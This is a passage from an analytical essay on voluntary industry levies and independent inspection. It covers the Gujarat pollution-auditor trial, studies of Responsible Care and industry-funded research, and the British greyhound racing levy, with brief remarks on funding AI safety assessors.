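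Croson and Marks (2000), in *Step Returns in Threshold Public Goods*, measured the payoff from such a project by its step return, which is its total value to the group divided by its cost. The laboratory is worth 100 in total and costs 50, so its step return is 2. They combined the results of earlier experiments and ran a new one with low, medium and high step returns. Players gave more when the step return was higher. In the earlier experiments, players also tended to give more when they could get their money back.

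A levy with a funding target also needs a rule for money raised above it. Marks and Croson (1998), in *Alternative Rebate Rules in the Provision of a Threshold Public Good*, compared three rules: throwing the surplus away, returning it in proportion to what each player gave, and spending it on more of the public good. Players contributed most when the surplus was spent on more of the public good. This favours spending a levy's surplus on further safety work over returning it to contributors.

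Refunds suit a new levy better than an established one. A fund can hold firms' first payments in a separate account and return them if too few firms join. Once the regulator has spent the money on inspectors, it has nothing to refund. Applying a threshold every year would also make the regulator's income unstable, because one firm's departure could take the industry below the threshold and free all the others from paying.

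### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best experiment on how payment affects inspectors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the High Court had made certain industrial plants hire outside auditors to measure their pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who sent the report to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. According to the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which supported the research, none of the parties (the board, the industry or the auditors) thought the scheme was working. An audit often cost less than taking the pollution readings would have, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

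Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year trial with the board. It covered all 473 plants in the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat that had to have an audit. The researchers picked 233 of them at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. They made four changes for the plants in the new system:

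- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool, whatever the report found.
- Independent engineers revisited a random selection of plants to check the readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned a bonus for accuracy.

The researchers measured dishonesty directly by comparing auditors' readings with second readings at the same plants. Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. The news site Mongabay India (2025) reports that about 29% of reports under the old system falsely showed pollution within the limit. It also reports that auditors found 7% of plants over the limit for particulates (soot and dust), while the second readings showed that 59% were. This gap of 52 percentage points is larger than the 29% figure, presumably because the 29%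 also covers other pollutants.

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, which would take a rate of 29% down to about 6%. The change in how auditors were paid affected pollution as well as reporting. Plants under the new system reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or roughly a fifth of the typical spread between plants.

The regulator's power to punish plants severely was part of the reason for this. *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network that ran the trial, mentions plants that had their utilities cut off in the year before the trial began. Polluters have more to fear from a truthful report when the regulator receiving it can cut off their electricity.

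### Which of the four changes worked

The trial is strong evidence that the four changes together made auditors more honest. But every plant under the new system got all four, so the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from the central pool, the random assignment or the checks. The bonus's effect can be partly separated because it began only in the second year, so it can't explain any improvement before auditors knew about it. A difference between the two years might also reflect auditors' growing experience of the new system, though.

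The changes may depend on one another. Suppose an auditor charges 100 for an audit and spends 60 on taking honest readings, leaving a profit of 40. If a plant drops any auditor who reports a violation, an auditor who would otherwise have kept the job for another three years loses 120 in future profit by being honest. Random assignment and a central pool remove that loss, because the plant can no longer choose or drop the auditor. But the auditor can still save 60 by making up the readings. If engineers recheck one plant in five, and an auditor caught inventing readings loses work worth 400, inventing them costs 80 on average, so it's cheaper to take real ones. The fee also has to cover the cost of honest readings. At a fee of 50, an honest auditor would lose 10 on every audit.

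It is therefore risky to cite Gujarat as proof that pooled payment works by itself. Paying inspectors from a pool removes a reason to please the plant, but it gives them no reason to be careful. An industry that adopted the pool without the checks would be using a system that was not tested in Gujarat.

The state's later experience also suggests some caution. In January 2015, the board announced that it would assign auditors at random and have their work double-checked, according to 3ie. India's state auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), later examined 26 environmental audit reports. CAG's *Performance Audit Report of “Air Pollution Control by Government of Gujarat”* records that only six of them assessed the plant's total air emissions, and that five of those six got the figure wrong because the auditors had not converted the units for two of the pollutants. The board did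 not take the matter up. The sample is small, and the errors show a lack of competence, not necessarily of honesty. But independence does not guarantee that an auditor is competent or that the regulator will follow up on a bad report.

### From students and chimneys to large firms

Most of the laboratory games use groups of four or five, similar to an industry with a few large firms. The comparison is otherwise poor. Kosfeld's players earned an average of €23.90 for a session of about two hours, while a company deciding whether to pay millions will take advice, and its managers have to justify the cost to shareholders. These managers may care less about fairness than students do, or at least find it harder to give up profit for it.

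Firms can also do things that most of these games don't allow. Kosfeld's players could only vote yes or no, while firms can negotiate over the rate, sign contracts and talk to each other for months. Ledyard's survey lists communication as one of the stronger influences on cooperation, so the games may understate what firms can achieve. But players in these games have equal amounts of money and get equal benefits, whereas a firm that thinks it gets less out of the levy than its rivals can argue that an equal rate is unfair. The experiments are probably a better guide to the direction of an effect, such as whether refunds encourage people to pay, than to the percentage of firms that would pay a particular levy.

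The Gujarat experiment has the opposite strengths. The firms, auditors and money were real, but the auditors were measuring something that a second inspector could measure again. Some safety work can be checked in this way. A regulator can send a second vet to count injured greyhounds, or check whether an AI company ran the tests it claims to have run. But whether an AI model is safe enough to release is a matter of judgement, and when two honest assessors disagree, a second opinion can't show which of them is wrong. If assessors earned a bonus for agreeing with the second opinion, they would have a reason to guess what most of their colleagues think and keep unusual worries to themselves.

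Random assignment also works best when there are many companies and inspectors. With hundreds of plants, an auditor who offends one will probably be sent to another next year. With three AI companies and a handful of qualified assessors, an assessor would soon be assigned to the same company again, and might also hope for a job at one of the three. Random assignment would stop a company from choosing its assessor, but it would do little to stop assessors from worrying about what the company thinks of them.

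The most important difference is that a court and the board backed the pool in Gujarat, and the plants couldn't leave. A court had imposed the audits, and when manufacturers returned to complain that the scheme was useless, the High Court ruled against them in 2010. The High Court also ordered the board to take "all necessary follow up steps" on the reports, according to a Harvard Kennedy School teaching case (2016). 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* reports that the board approved the changes the researchers tested and had members on the study team.

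If an industry set up its own pool to pay inspectors, a firm could no longer withhold an inspector's fee, but it could still withhold its payment to the pool. This matters more when fewer firms pay. A voluntary pool funded equally by 473 plants would lose about 0.2% of its income if one left, while one funded equally by three companies would lose a third.

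## Statistical studies of voluntary programmes and industry-funded research

Firms normally choose whether to join a voluntary programme, unlike the plants in Gujarat, so researchers have to adjust as best they can for differences between members and non-members.

Responsible Care, which the US chemical industry's trade association launched in 1989, is one of the most closely studied voluntary programmes. It isn't a levy, but it raises the same question of whether volunteering makes firms behave better.

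### Responsible Care and its members

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. The trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded by making every member adopt Responsible Care. Its codes contain over 100 management practices but set no targets for pollution. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) points out that a firm could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices.

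Enforcement was weak. Each firm assessed its own progress, and at first only a consultant knew how any individual firm was doing. From 1996, the association gave a committee the names of firms that had fallen behind, and the committee urged them to do more. According to Nash in *Industry Codes of Practice*, some firms reportedly resigned under this pressure, though the association said it had not expelled any.

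King and Lenox compared members with other chemical firms from 1987 to 1996. They used the Toxic Release Inventory, a government database in which US plants report their emissions, and gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals. Their sample covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms, of which 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Large plants emit more, so King and Lenox predicted each plant's emissions from its number of employees and its branch of the industry. They scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below the prediction.

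Large, well-known firms that specialised in chemicals were more likely to be members. This fits Olson's argument that a firm will contribute if it gets enough of the benefit itself. But members also tended to pollute more than similar firms, and to work in more polluting branches of the industry. King and Lenox suggest that such firms had more to gain from the protection of a respectable programme. After an accident, for example, a firm could use its membership to argue that it had followed accepted practice.

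Members' scores also improved more slowly than those of non-members after 1990. The difference was modest, at about a ninth of the typical spread in firms' annual improvement. When King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant. That test can detect an effect only from firms that joined or left during the period, so it reveals little about the 130 that were members from the start. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about claiming that the programme did harm, but more confident that it did not speed up members' improvement.

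They also compared the years before and after the programme began. Non-members' annual rate of emissions cuts rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' rose by about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn campaigners' attention to the firms outside it. If so, Responsible Care did reduce pollution, but a comparison between members and non-members would make it look ineffective.

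The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly 50% over the period, so the association could have truthfully reported impressive progress. Its recent report, *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (American Chemistry Council, 2025), gives a 6% reduction in members' hazardous air pollutants since 2017 but no figures for non-members, so it also can't show what the firms would have done without the programme.

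### Did bad firms join, or did joining make firms worse?

Suppose members of a voluntary programme cut their pollution by 2% a year and non-members by 5%. This comparison doesn't show whether the programme helped. If the members own old plants that are hard to clean up, they might have managed only 1% without the programme, in which case it helped. If they would have managed 4%, the programme slowed their cuts, perhaps because membership reduced the pressure on them to improve.

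Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to separate these explanations by looking at why a plant's owner had joined. When a company joins, all its plants join, so conditions at one plant can bring the others into the programme. If Dow Chemical faces local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey, for example, it has more reason to join Responsible Care, which would also bring in its plant in Louisiana. The pressure in New Jersey shouldn't directly affect pollution in Louisiana, so if the Louisiana plant then pollutes more than similar plants elsewhere, the programme is a likely cause. Economists call this kind of outside influence on a decision an instrumental variable.

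Gamper-Rabindran and Finger studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that membership in the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average, compared with an equivalent plant outside it. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase would offset nearly four years of reductions.

Their method assumes that plants with the same owner don't affect one another. If Dow used what it learned in New Jersey to cut pollution in Louisiana, the method would make the programme look better than it was, so that can't explain the result. But if Dow spent its clean-up budget in New Jersey and had less left for Louisiana, the method could lead to the extra pollution being attributed to the programme.

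The size of the increase is also less certain than a figure like 15.9% suggests. An earlier draft, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used a smaller sample and found no reduction in pollution relative to plant size. Some versions of the analysis showed a 7–9% increase in air pollution on the same measure. The draft also concluded that the firms that joined were mostly those that found it harder to cut pollution. Simple comparisons therefore made the programme look worse than it was, but correcting for this still showed no benefit.

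Studies of other programmes have been more favourable. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) report that some researchers find voluntary programmes quite effective, while others find them useless or worse. However, the favourable studies they cite examined a programme run by the US Environmental Protection Agency rather than by an industry.

Responsible Care itself seems to have done better at preventing accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) covers 2,963 plants over the same years and finds that joining reduced members' accidents. The results are less contradictory than they look, because an industry that regulates itself to protect its reputation has more reason to prevent explosions than slightly excessive emissions. An explosion makes the news and damages every chemical company's reputation, while few people notice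 if a plant emits slightly more than it should.

### Expulsion, certification and government inspectors

The prospect of expulsion might discourage bad firms from joining a programme to protect their reputations. Lenox and Nash examined this in a 2003 study of four trade-association programmes and more than 4,000 US firms in the chemical, textile, and pulp and paper industries. According to Lenox's summary in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (2003), more polluting firms tended to join at least one of the programmes, while cleaner firms tended to join another. Only the programmes that avoided attracting the worst firms had a history of expelling members who broke the rules.

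Lenox rightly describes the link with expulsion as speculation, because the study has thousands of firms but only four programmes, which differ in many other ways. For example, Nash reports that only about a third of the textile association's members took part in its programme, and that those that did tended to supply clothing companies, such as Levi's, that had their own codes of conduct. Customers like these could attract cleaner firms to a programme even if it never expelled anyone. A programme can also expel a polluter more easily if most of its other members are clean.

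Expelling a firm would be awkward for a regulator that depends on a levy, because the regulator would lose the firm's money and the firm might be glad to stop paying.

Independent checks are another way to stop firms from joining in name only. The association began offering optional checks in 1994, but their purpose was narrow. According to Nash, an inspection team would confirm that a company had a written plan for transport accidents, but would not assess whether the plan worked. The teams included chemical-industry managers as well as outsiders. The association hired a single consultancy to run all the checks, so a company couldn't choose a more lenient inspector, but the consultancy still depended on a body that the companies controlled.

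When the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported Lenox's findings, the industry replied that it had replaced the old codes and added a security programme with third-party verification. The association now has outside checks at nearly 1,200 facilities. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger limit their warning to programmes that resemble Responsible Care before 2002 or that lack independent certification. Their results are therefore good evidence against relying on firms to assess themselves, but weak evidence about the programme today.

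In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later listed features that more successful programmes share, including impartial checks, often by third parties, and pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation to discipline members.

Some forms of government pressure seem to work better than others, however. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied US industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to learn when plants that had promised to regulate themselves actually did so. Plants were more likely to keep the promise if regulators were watching them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor record of obeying the law.

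The result on threats complicates the theory that firms will pay a voluntary levy to avoid a law, because a threat may persuade a firm to sign up without giving it any reason to do more than the minimum. This may not matter much for the levy itself, since the fund can check whether a firm has paid. It matters more for the safety rules that come with the levy, because a firm can claim to follow them while doing little.

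Short and Toffel did not assign threats at random, though. Regulators are more likely to threaten a plant they already distrust, and such a plant might have broken its promise anyway. The finding on surveillance has the same problem to some extent, although regulators who watch troublesome plants more closely would tend to make surveillance look less effective. The study gives little support to the idea that self-regulation can replace government inspectors, because the plants that most needed to improve were the least likely to do so voluntarily.

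### When companies pay for research

Levies often pay for research as well as inspection, which raises the worry that researchers will find what their funder wants. The best evidence on this comes from medicine, where companies sponsor many of the studies of their own products. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017), in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, reviewed 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored drug and device studies with others. They carried out the review for Cochrane, an organisation that collects and assesses medical evidence.

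Their main results are risk ratios. A risk ratio of 1.27 means that an outcome was 1.27 times as common in sponsored studies as in other studies. The last column of the table gives the range of values that the data reasonably support.

| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The study found that the product worked | 1.27 | 1.19–1.37 |
| The study found favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 |
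| The study reached a favourable conclusion | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 |
| The conclusion agreed with the results | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 |

If 60 out of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 76 out of 100 sponsored studies would. If 60 of the independent studies reached a favourable conclusion, about 80 of the sponsored ones would. The estimate for harms is too imprecise to show whether sponsorship makes a difference.

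Sponsored studies did not seem to be done less carefully. They were about as good as other studies at randomly assigning patients to treatments, and better at concealing who got which treatment. An innocent explanation for some of the difference in results is that companies pay to test products they already have reason to think will work. A less innocent one is that they test a new drug against a weak alternative, such as a low dose of a rival.

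A company that picks a promising drug should get better results, but that doesn't explain why the conclusions of sponsored studies match their results less often, as the last row of the table shows. This suggests that some sponsored studies present their findings more favourably than the results justify.

By contrast, *Responsible Gambling Research and Industry Funding Biases* (Ladouceur, Shaffer and colleagues, 2019) compared studies of measures meant to prevent gambling harm and found no significant difference between those with industry funding and those without. Several of its authors have declared funding from gambling companies, which gave them a stake in the result but doesn't make it wrong.

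A more basic problem is that responsible gambling research is a small field, and a small comparison can easily miss a real bias. Suppose the true effect were as large as in medicine, so that 60% of independent studies and 76% of industry-funded ones had favourable results. A comparison of 20 studies of each kind would fail to find a significant difference about four times in five. It would need about 130 of each to have an 80% chance of finding one. "No significant difference" may therefore mean that there is no bias, or that there were too few studies to detect it.

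Critics also worry that industry funding affects which questions researchers study, which this kind of comparison can't measure. Livingstone and Adams (2016), in *Clear principles are needed for integrity in gambling research*, argue that gambling money has shaped the field as a whole. For example, a fund might pay for twenty studies of how to help gamblers set spending limits, and none of whether faster gambling machines cause more harm. All twenty could be honest and well designed, and their findings might match those of twenty independently funded studies on spending limits perfectly, but the question about machines would still be unanswered.

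To detect whether funders avoid awkward questions, researchers have to compare what different funders choose to study. *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda* (Fabbri, Lai and colleagues, 2018) reviewed such comparisons, mostly in health research, and found that industry tends to favour questions about products and activities that it can sell. But companies and governments may have good reasons to fund different things, so a difference in topics does not prove that anyone avoided an awkward question.

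The medical evidence is about companies that pay for research on their own products. A levy fund weakens that connection, since no single company has to choose the researcher or pay for the study. This should help when companies want different answers, for example if a study might show that one firm's product is more dangerous than another's, but much less when they all want the same answer. Companies that make gambling machines, for instance, would all prefer studies to find that the gambler is at fault instead of the machine, even if they pooled their money.

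## The greyhound racing levy in Britain, 1992 to 2026

Betting shops became legal in Britain in 1961, and they could take bets on greyhounds without paying the sport anything. Horse racing received a levy from bookmakers, but greyhound racing did not, because the government accepted the bookmakers' argument that most greyhound races took place in the evening, when the shops were shut.

Amphlett's *Greyhound Tracks versus The Bookies and The Fund* describes how the sport's authorities tried to raise the money another way in the 1970s. They wanted to charge tracks for every race that betting shops broadcast, and to refuse a licence to any track that didn't pay. The bookmakers threatened to finance their own governing body, and in 1976 Ladbrokes bought a company that owned six tracks. This threat of exit meant the authorities could have lost tracks as well as money.

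The present levy originated in the Budget of March 1992. The Chancellor, Norman Lamont, gave horse racing some of the income from betting tax and said he hoped that voluntary arrangements would do something similar for greyhounds. The chief executive of Ladbrokes set up a trust to collect contributions. Nine months later it had not received a cheque from any bookmaker, although the chief executive admitted that greyhounds brought in 21% of his company's turnover. According to Amphlett, the two sides then made a deal because the tracks feared that the bookmakers would hand out the money as they pleased, and the bookmakers feared that the government would make them pay. Together they created the British Greyhound Racing Fund, which collected £830,000 in its first year.

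If Amphlett is right about the bookmakers' motives, the threat of legislation persuaded some firms to pay. But many small and medium-sized bookmakers refused, and in 1995 an MP told the House of Commons that the arrangement wasn't working, with only 57% of payments coming in. The bookmakers later agreed to raise the rate from 0.4% to 0.6%, after Lord Lipsey, a Labour peer whom they liked, became chairman of the track owners' board in 2004. Income rose to £13.8m in 2008–09.

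### Bets that moved outside the levy

Income has since fallen by half, and firms that refuse to pay are only part of the reason. In 2016, Ladbrokes paid the fund 6p when a customer staked £10 on a greyhound in one of its shops, but nothing when the customer placed the same bet on its website. Like every large bookmaker except bet365, it left its online betting out of the levy. Ladbrokes could therefore pay the agreed rate on every bet in its shops, and have its auditors confirm this, while paying nothing on more and more of its customers' bets.

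This is erosion of the levy base, and it can cost a fund a lot of money even if no firm stops paying. *The Economic Impact of Greyhound Racing in the UK*, a study by Oliver & Ohlbaum that GBGB commissioned, uses figures from the Gambling Commission, the public body that licenses bookmakers. Customers staked £1,505m on greyhounds in 2015, including £1,221m (81%) in shops. By 2019 the total had risen 12% to £1,679m, but the amount staked in shops had fallen to £1,007m (60%). A levy of 0.6% on shop stakes alone would have raised £7.3m in 2015 and £6.0m in 2019.

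Some firms did refuse outright. GBGB, the regulator, complained in its *Open Letter to Bookmakers* (2018) that some major companies paid nothing and that others paid on only some of their shops. A fund can deal with a refusal by persuading that firm to join, but it can deal with erosion only by persuading the firms that already pay to accept a new formula and pay more.

### All or nobody

GBGB spent several years asking bookmakers to contribute. In February 2016 a committee of MPs called on all bookmakers to pay, "whether they trade from the High Street or trade online". The sports minister intervened without success, and the government then appointed Lord Lipsey to mediate.

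Ladbrokes Coral was the first large company to give way, agreeing in August 2017 to pay on its offshore betting from the start of 2018. It attached no conditions, and its chief executive told Racing Post that he hoped others would follow. The company had more to gain than most bookmakers because some of what it paid came back through its four tracks, which received £707,230 from the fund in 2017–18. That fits Olson's argument about large beneficiaries, but it can't explain why bet365, which the fund's accounts don't list as a track owner, had been paying on its online bets all along.

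The other companies were more cautious. According to GBGB, by May 2018 some of them were willing to pay on online bets if every bookmaker did. GBGB called this condition "not unreasonable" but feared that none of them would end up paying. The condition was in effect a participation threshold of 100%, which lets even a small bookmaker stop all the large ones from paying.

The large companies went ahead without full participation. Paddy Power Betfair, Betfred, William Hill and Sky Betting & Gaming agreed to pay on online bets from 1 January 2019. BGRF's *Annual Report & Accounts 2017/18* (2019) welcomed the deal and said the fund would soon contact the companies that still weren't paying. Theory suggests that firms will waive a participation threshold if they would gain by paying even without the last few, and these firms behaved that way. The fund's chairman, Joe Scanlon, gave much of the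 credit for the deal to the gambling minister and her team, so the firms were also under pressure.

Animal charities quoted an estimate that the deal was worth £3m. The fund's income rose by £1.9m, from £6.95m in 2018–19 to £8.87m in 2019–20. The fund collects its money six months in arrears, so the 2019–20 figure covers bets up to September 2019 and includes only nine months of the new online payments. If £3m was an annual estimate, nine months would have brought in £2.25m, which is closer to the actual rise.

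### What 96% coverage leaves out

The fund's income did not stay at that level. The table combines figures from the fund, the government, Amphlett, and Oliver & Ohlbaum.

| Year | Income |
|---|---|
| First year | £0.83m |
| 2008–09 | £13.8m |
| 2010 | £7.8m |
| 2016–17 | £7.51m |
| 2017–18 | £7.42m |
| 2018–19 | £6.95m |
| 2019–20 | £8.87m |
| 2021–22 | £6.65m |
| 2022–23 | £7.6m |
| 2023–24 | £7.3m |
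| 2024–25 | £6.75m |

The fund now collects less than it did before the online deal. Yet in the summer 2025 message reporting the latest fall, Scanlon claimed the support of around 96% of the betting-shop market.

Both statements can be true, because the 96% figure reflects which firms pay, not how much their customers bet. It also leaves out online betting, which by 2021 accounted for about half of greyhound turnover. Shops took £740m in greyhound bets that year. If firms with 4% of that paid nothing, they would have cost the fund about £180,000, only a third of the £550,000 by which its income fell in 2024–25.

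Scanlon blamed most of the fall on customers betting less. Bookmakers had begun to check whether customers could afford their losses, the cost of living had risen, and a free television channel that showed the races had closed. Tracks were also running more races with fewer than six dogs, and by one estimate a race with five attracts up to 20% less in bets. A law that made every bookmaker pay the same 0.6% would not address any of these causes.

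However, the fund may be missing more than £180,000. Customers staked £1,478m on greyhounds in shops and online in 2021, and 0.6% of that is £8.9m. Oliver & Ohlbaum put the levy at £7.3m in 2022, about 82% of that sum. Some of the gap may come from smaller online firms that don't pay, bets on races abroad, or betting exchanges, which pay on a different base.

The exchange formula makes a large difference to what a betting exchange owes. In 2021 bookmakers kept about 14.4% of what customers staked on greyhounds, so a levy of 0.6% of turnover equalled about 4.2% of their revenue after winnings. If an exchange matches £10m of bets and keeps £200,000 in commission, 4.2% of that commission is about £8,300. At 0.6% of turnover, the exchange would owe £60,000, or 30% of its commission.

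The fund can't easily find out how much money it is missing. In 2017–18 only three companies (bet365, Ladbrokes Coral and William Hill) supplied certificates from their auditors, and William Hill's covered only its shops. Most of the major bookmakers now supply certificates, though these can be expensive for small firms. The fund also publishes a list of payers, which named 24 bookmakers in 2017–18, and offers new contributors a place on its "Roll of Honour". The list gives no amounts and doesn't name the firms that refuse, so customers would have to notice that a bookmaker was missing.

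The fund employs a consultant to persuade the remaining non-payers to contribute. Scanlon says all the major online firms now pay, but the BGRF states on its website only that "the majority" of them do.

### Has income really fallen by 67%?

In GBGB's *Petition launched to introduce a statutory levy on bookmakers*, the regulator claims that the levy fell by 67% in real terms between 2008–09 and 2024–25. Before inflation, the fall from £13.8m to £6.75m is 51%. For the real fall to be 67%, prices must have risen by about 48% over those 16 years. Oliver & Ohlbaum's adjustments for inflation imply that prices rose by about 47% between 2010 and their report, which covers only part of the period. GBGB's figure therefore looks about right, and may be slightly too low. (Amphlett's claim that £13.8m in 2008–09 is worth £55.5m today is plainly wrong, since it would mean that prices had quadrupled.)

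But GBGB measures the fall from the fund's best year. Oliver & Ohlbaum's series starts in 2010, when income was already down to £7.8m, and shows a real fall of 31% by 2022. In October 2023, Scanlon put the fall over the previous ten years at nearly 25%. The fund's annual income fell by about £6m in the two years or so after its peak, and by only about £1m in the next fifteen.

GBGB attributed the decline to customers moving online. That explanation fits the years after 2015, when the share of bets in shops fell steadily, but customers don't usually change their habits fast enough to cut a levy by more than 40% in two years. The recession may have contributed, or one or two large payers may have changed what they counted. The date of that drop matters for the campaign, because anyone who hears "67%" will probably imagine a long decline continuing at the same speed, when the recent decline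 has been much slower.

The petition's other main figure, a bookmaker turnover of £800m on licensed greyhound racing in 2022–23, is harder to reconcile with the accounts. At 0.6%, that turnover would have produced £4.8m, but the fund collected £7.6m that year. The £800m may refer only to betting shops.

### Who gives out the money, and who gets it

The fund's board has links to grant recipients beyond GBGB's seven seats. According to its accounts, the fund awarded about £6.8m in 2017–18. GBGB received £2.3m, and eight people who served on the fund's board that year were also directors of GBGB. Tracks with links to the fund's directors received about £2.2m. The Greyhound Trust, a charity that finds homes for retired dogs, received £1.4m, and three of the fund's directors, including Scanlon, were among its trustees. More than 85% of the money went to organisations connected to a board member.

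The fund discloses all this, and in a small sport a knowledgeable director with no connections would be hard to find. But in the accounts, the rule that keeps directors out of decisions on their own grants covers only "racecourse improvement grants", which came to £97,954, or less than 2% of the total. The fund awards most of the rest through its annual budget, and it gives support for vets and security to all tracks on the same terms, which leaves less room for favouritism. A formula can still favour those who choose it. In the 1990s the fund shared out prize money according to how much betting each track's own pool took, and Amphlett reports that Walthamstow received something like 50 times as much as nearby Harlow.

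Five of GBGB's nominees to the fund's board had links to tracks that received grants, and all five were also directors of GBGB. The regulator's board therefore included people from businesses that it licensed. Bookmakers also paid into the fund while owning tracks that received grants from it. Tracks that belonged to Ladbrokes Coral or William Hill for at least part of the year received £1.04m, about 15% of all grants.

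The clearest record of payers using their power over the budget comes from 2003. The track owners' board had launched a plan to control the copyright in its runners and form, which would have let it charge bookmakers more. The bookmakers raised prize money at their own tracks and offered other tracks better contracts, and their directors on the fund's board refused to approve the budget for 2004. The plan soon collapsed. The fund's budget paid for welfare and drug testing as well as prize money, so the bookmakers were willing to hold up funding for that work over a commercial dispute. This isn't evidence that they have ever blocked an inspection or a safety rule.

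Bookmakers' influence doesn't depend only on the levy. In 2022 tracks received £59.1m, about 65% of their revenue, from selling live pictures of their races, ultimately to bookmakers. A statutory levy would stop bookmakers from withholding their 0.6%, but they could still refuse to buy a track's pictures.

### From drug tests to vets

The first budget reflected what bookmakers wanted. About 55% of it went on drug testing and a "flying squad" of inspectors, 22% on grants to tracks, 12% on prize money and 6% on a national scheme to link betting between tracks. The remaining 5%, or £42,000, went to welfare, in the form of rehoming retired dogs. Drug testing has some benefit for the dogs, but bookmakers had their own interest in preventing race fixing.

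Welfare's share has risen a great deal since. It was about 26% in 2008–09 and 42% in 2016, and passed half in 2019. Scanlon now says grants go almost entirely to welfare or related matters. But the total was shrinking for much of this time, so welfare received less in 2016 (£3.1m) than in 2008–09 (£3.6m), even before adjusting for inflation.

The fund also counts as welfare the grants that help tracks pay for the vets GBGB's rules require at every meeting. In the 2000s bookmakers objected to grants of this sort, arguing that vets and safe running surfaces were normal costs of running a stadium. They had a financial motive, but their argument is good. If a track would have hired the vet anyway, a grant of £10,000 saves the track £10,000 and does nothing for the dogs. The grant does help the dogs if the track would otherwise have closed or broken the rule. Both kinds of grant are classed as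 "welfare", so that share of the budget doesn't show how much of the money helps the dogs.

Some of the older grants are easier to judge. In 2008–09 the fund put £800,000 towards a new restaurant development. As late as 2017–18 it spent £20,000 on a public-address system at Romford, one of Ladbrokes Coral's tracks, and £7,085 on carpets at Doncaster. It has since restricted grants for track improvements to projects related to welfare, and pays up to 75% of the cost, to a maximum of £10,000 per track each year.

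### The campaign for a compulsory levy

GBGB wants a compulsory levy set at a rate closer to horse racing's. The government said in October 2020 that it had no plans for a mandatory levy and would keep encouraging the remaining bookmakers to join, according to Parallel Parliament. Ministers have since been willing to compel gambling companies to fund work on gambling harm, so they have no general objection to compulsory levies.

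Voluntary payments have continued in British greyhound racing, although in theory a minister could end them by withdrawing the threat of a law. Income fell after 2020, but the pandemic had closed betting shops, and the major firms kept paying. They may think a future government could change its mind, or they may value the races enough to pay 0.6% without a threat. The case is only weak evidence against the theory, because a minister with "no plans" for a law has not ruled one out.

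A levy set by law, like horse racing's, could raise much more. Oliver & Ohlbaum give the horse-racing rate as 10% of bookmakers' revenue from the sport after winnings, while the greyhound levy brought in the equivalent of 3.4%. Bookmakers kept £213m from greyhound bets in 2021, and 10% of that would have been £21.3m, nearly three times what the fund received. Most of the difference comes from the higher rate rather than from compulsion, because a 0.6% contribution from every greyhound bet that year would have raised only £8.9m.

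Compulsion did help horse racing collect from offshore bookmakers. A reform in 2017 extended its levy to them by law, while GBGB was still trying to persuade them one at a time. The horse-racing levy raised £108.9m in 2024–25, according to HBLB (2025), the board that collects it. This was the most since the reform, although betting turnover had fallen for a third year. A levy on turnover would have fallen too, but this one is charged on what bookmakers keep, and they had an unusually profitable February and March. The drawback is that the sport loses income when customers win more than usual.

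A statutory levy also gives the government control over the rate. Ministers began a review of the horse-racing levy in 2024 and ended it in March 2026 without changing the rate. Brant Dunshea, chief executive of the British Horseracing Authority, complained in Sporting Life's *British Horseracing Authority chief executive Brant Dunshea calls for halt* that this had taken almost three years. He said that British racing received less than 3% from betting, compared with 7.7% in France and 8.4% in Ireland. Like GBGB, he represents a sport that would get the extra money, but his complaint is a warning to GBGB that a law wouldn't end the argument about money. GBGB's own proposal would leave the sport and the bookmakers to negotiate the final rate. For now, GBGB again has to ask bookmakers for money. Philip Davies found them receptive in March 2026, but added that they had "had quite a year of it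 themselves" because of taxes and restrictions.

### Bans in Wales and Scotland

Animal charities once shared GBGB's wish for a compulsory levy. Responding to the 2019 deal, Clarissa Baldwin, who chaired a group of them called the Greyhound Forum, welcomed the extra money but said that it did not go far enough to solve the sport's welfare problems. Only a mandatory levy would do, in the group's view. (She contrasted the £3m with £2.6 billion in bookmakers' profit, which can't be profit from greyhounds, since customers staked only £1.7 billion on them that year.)

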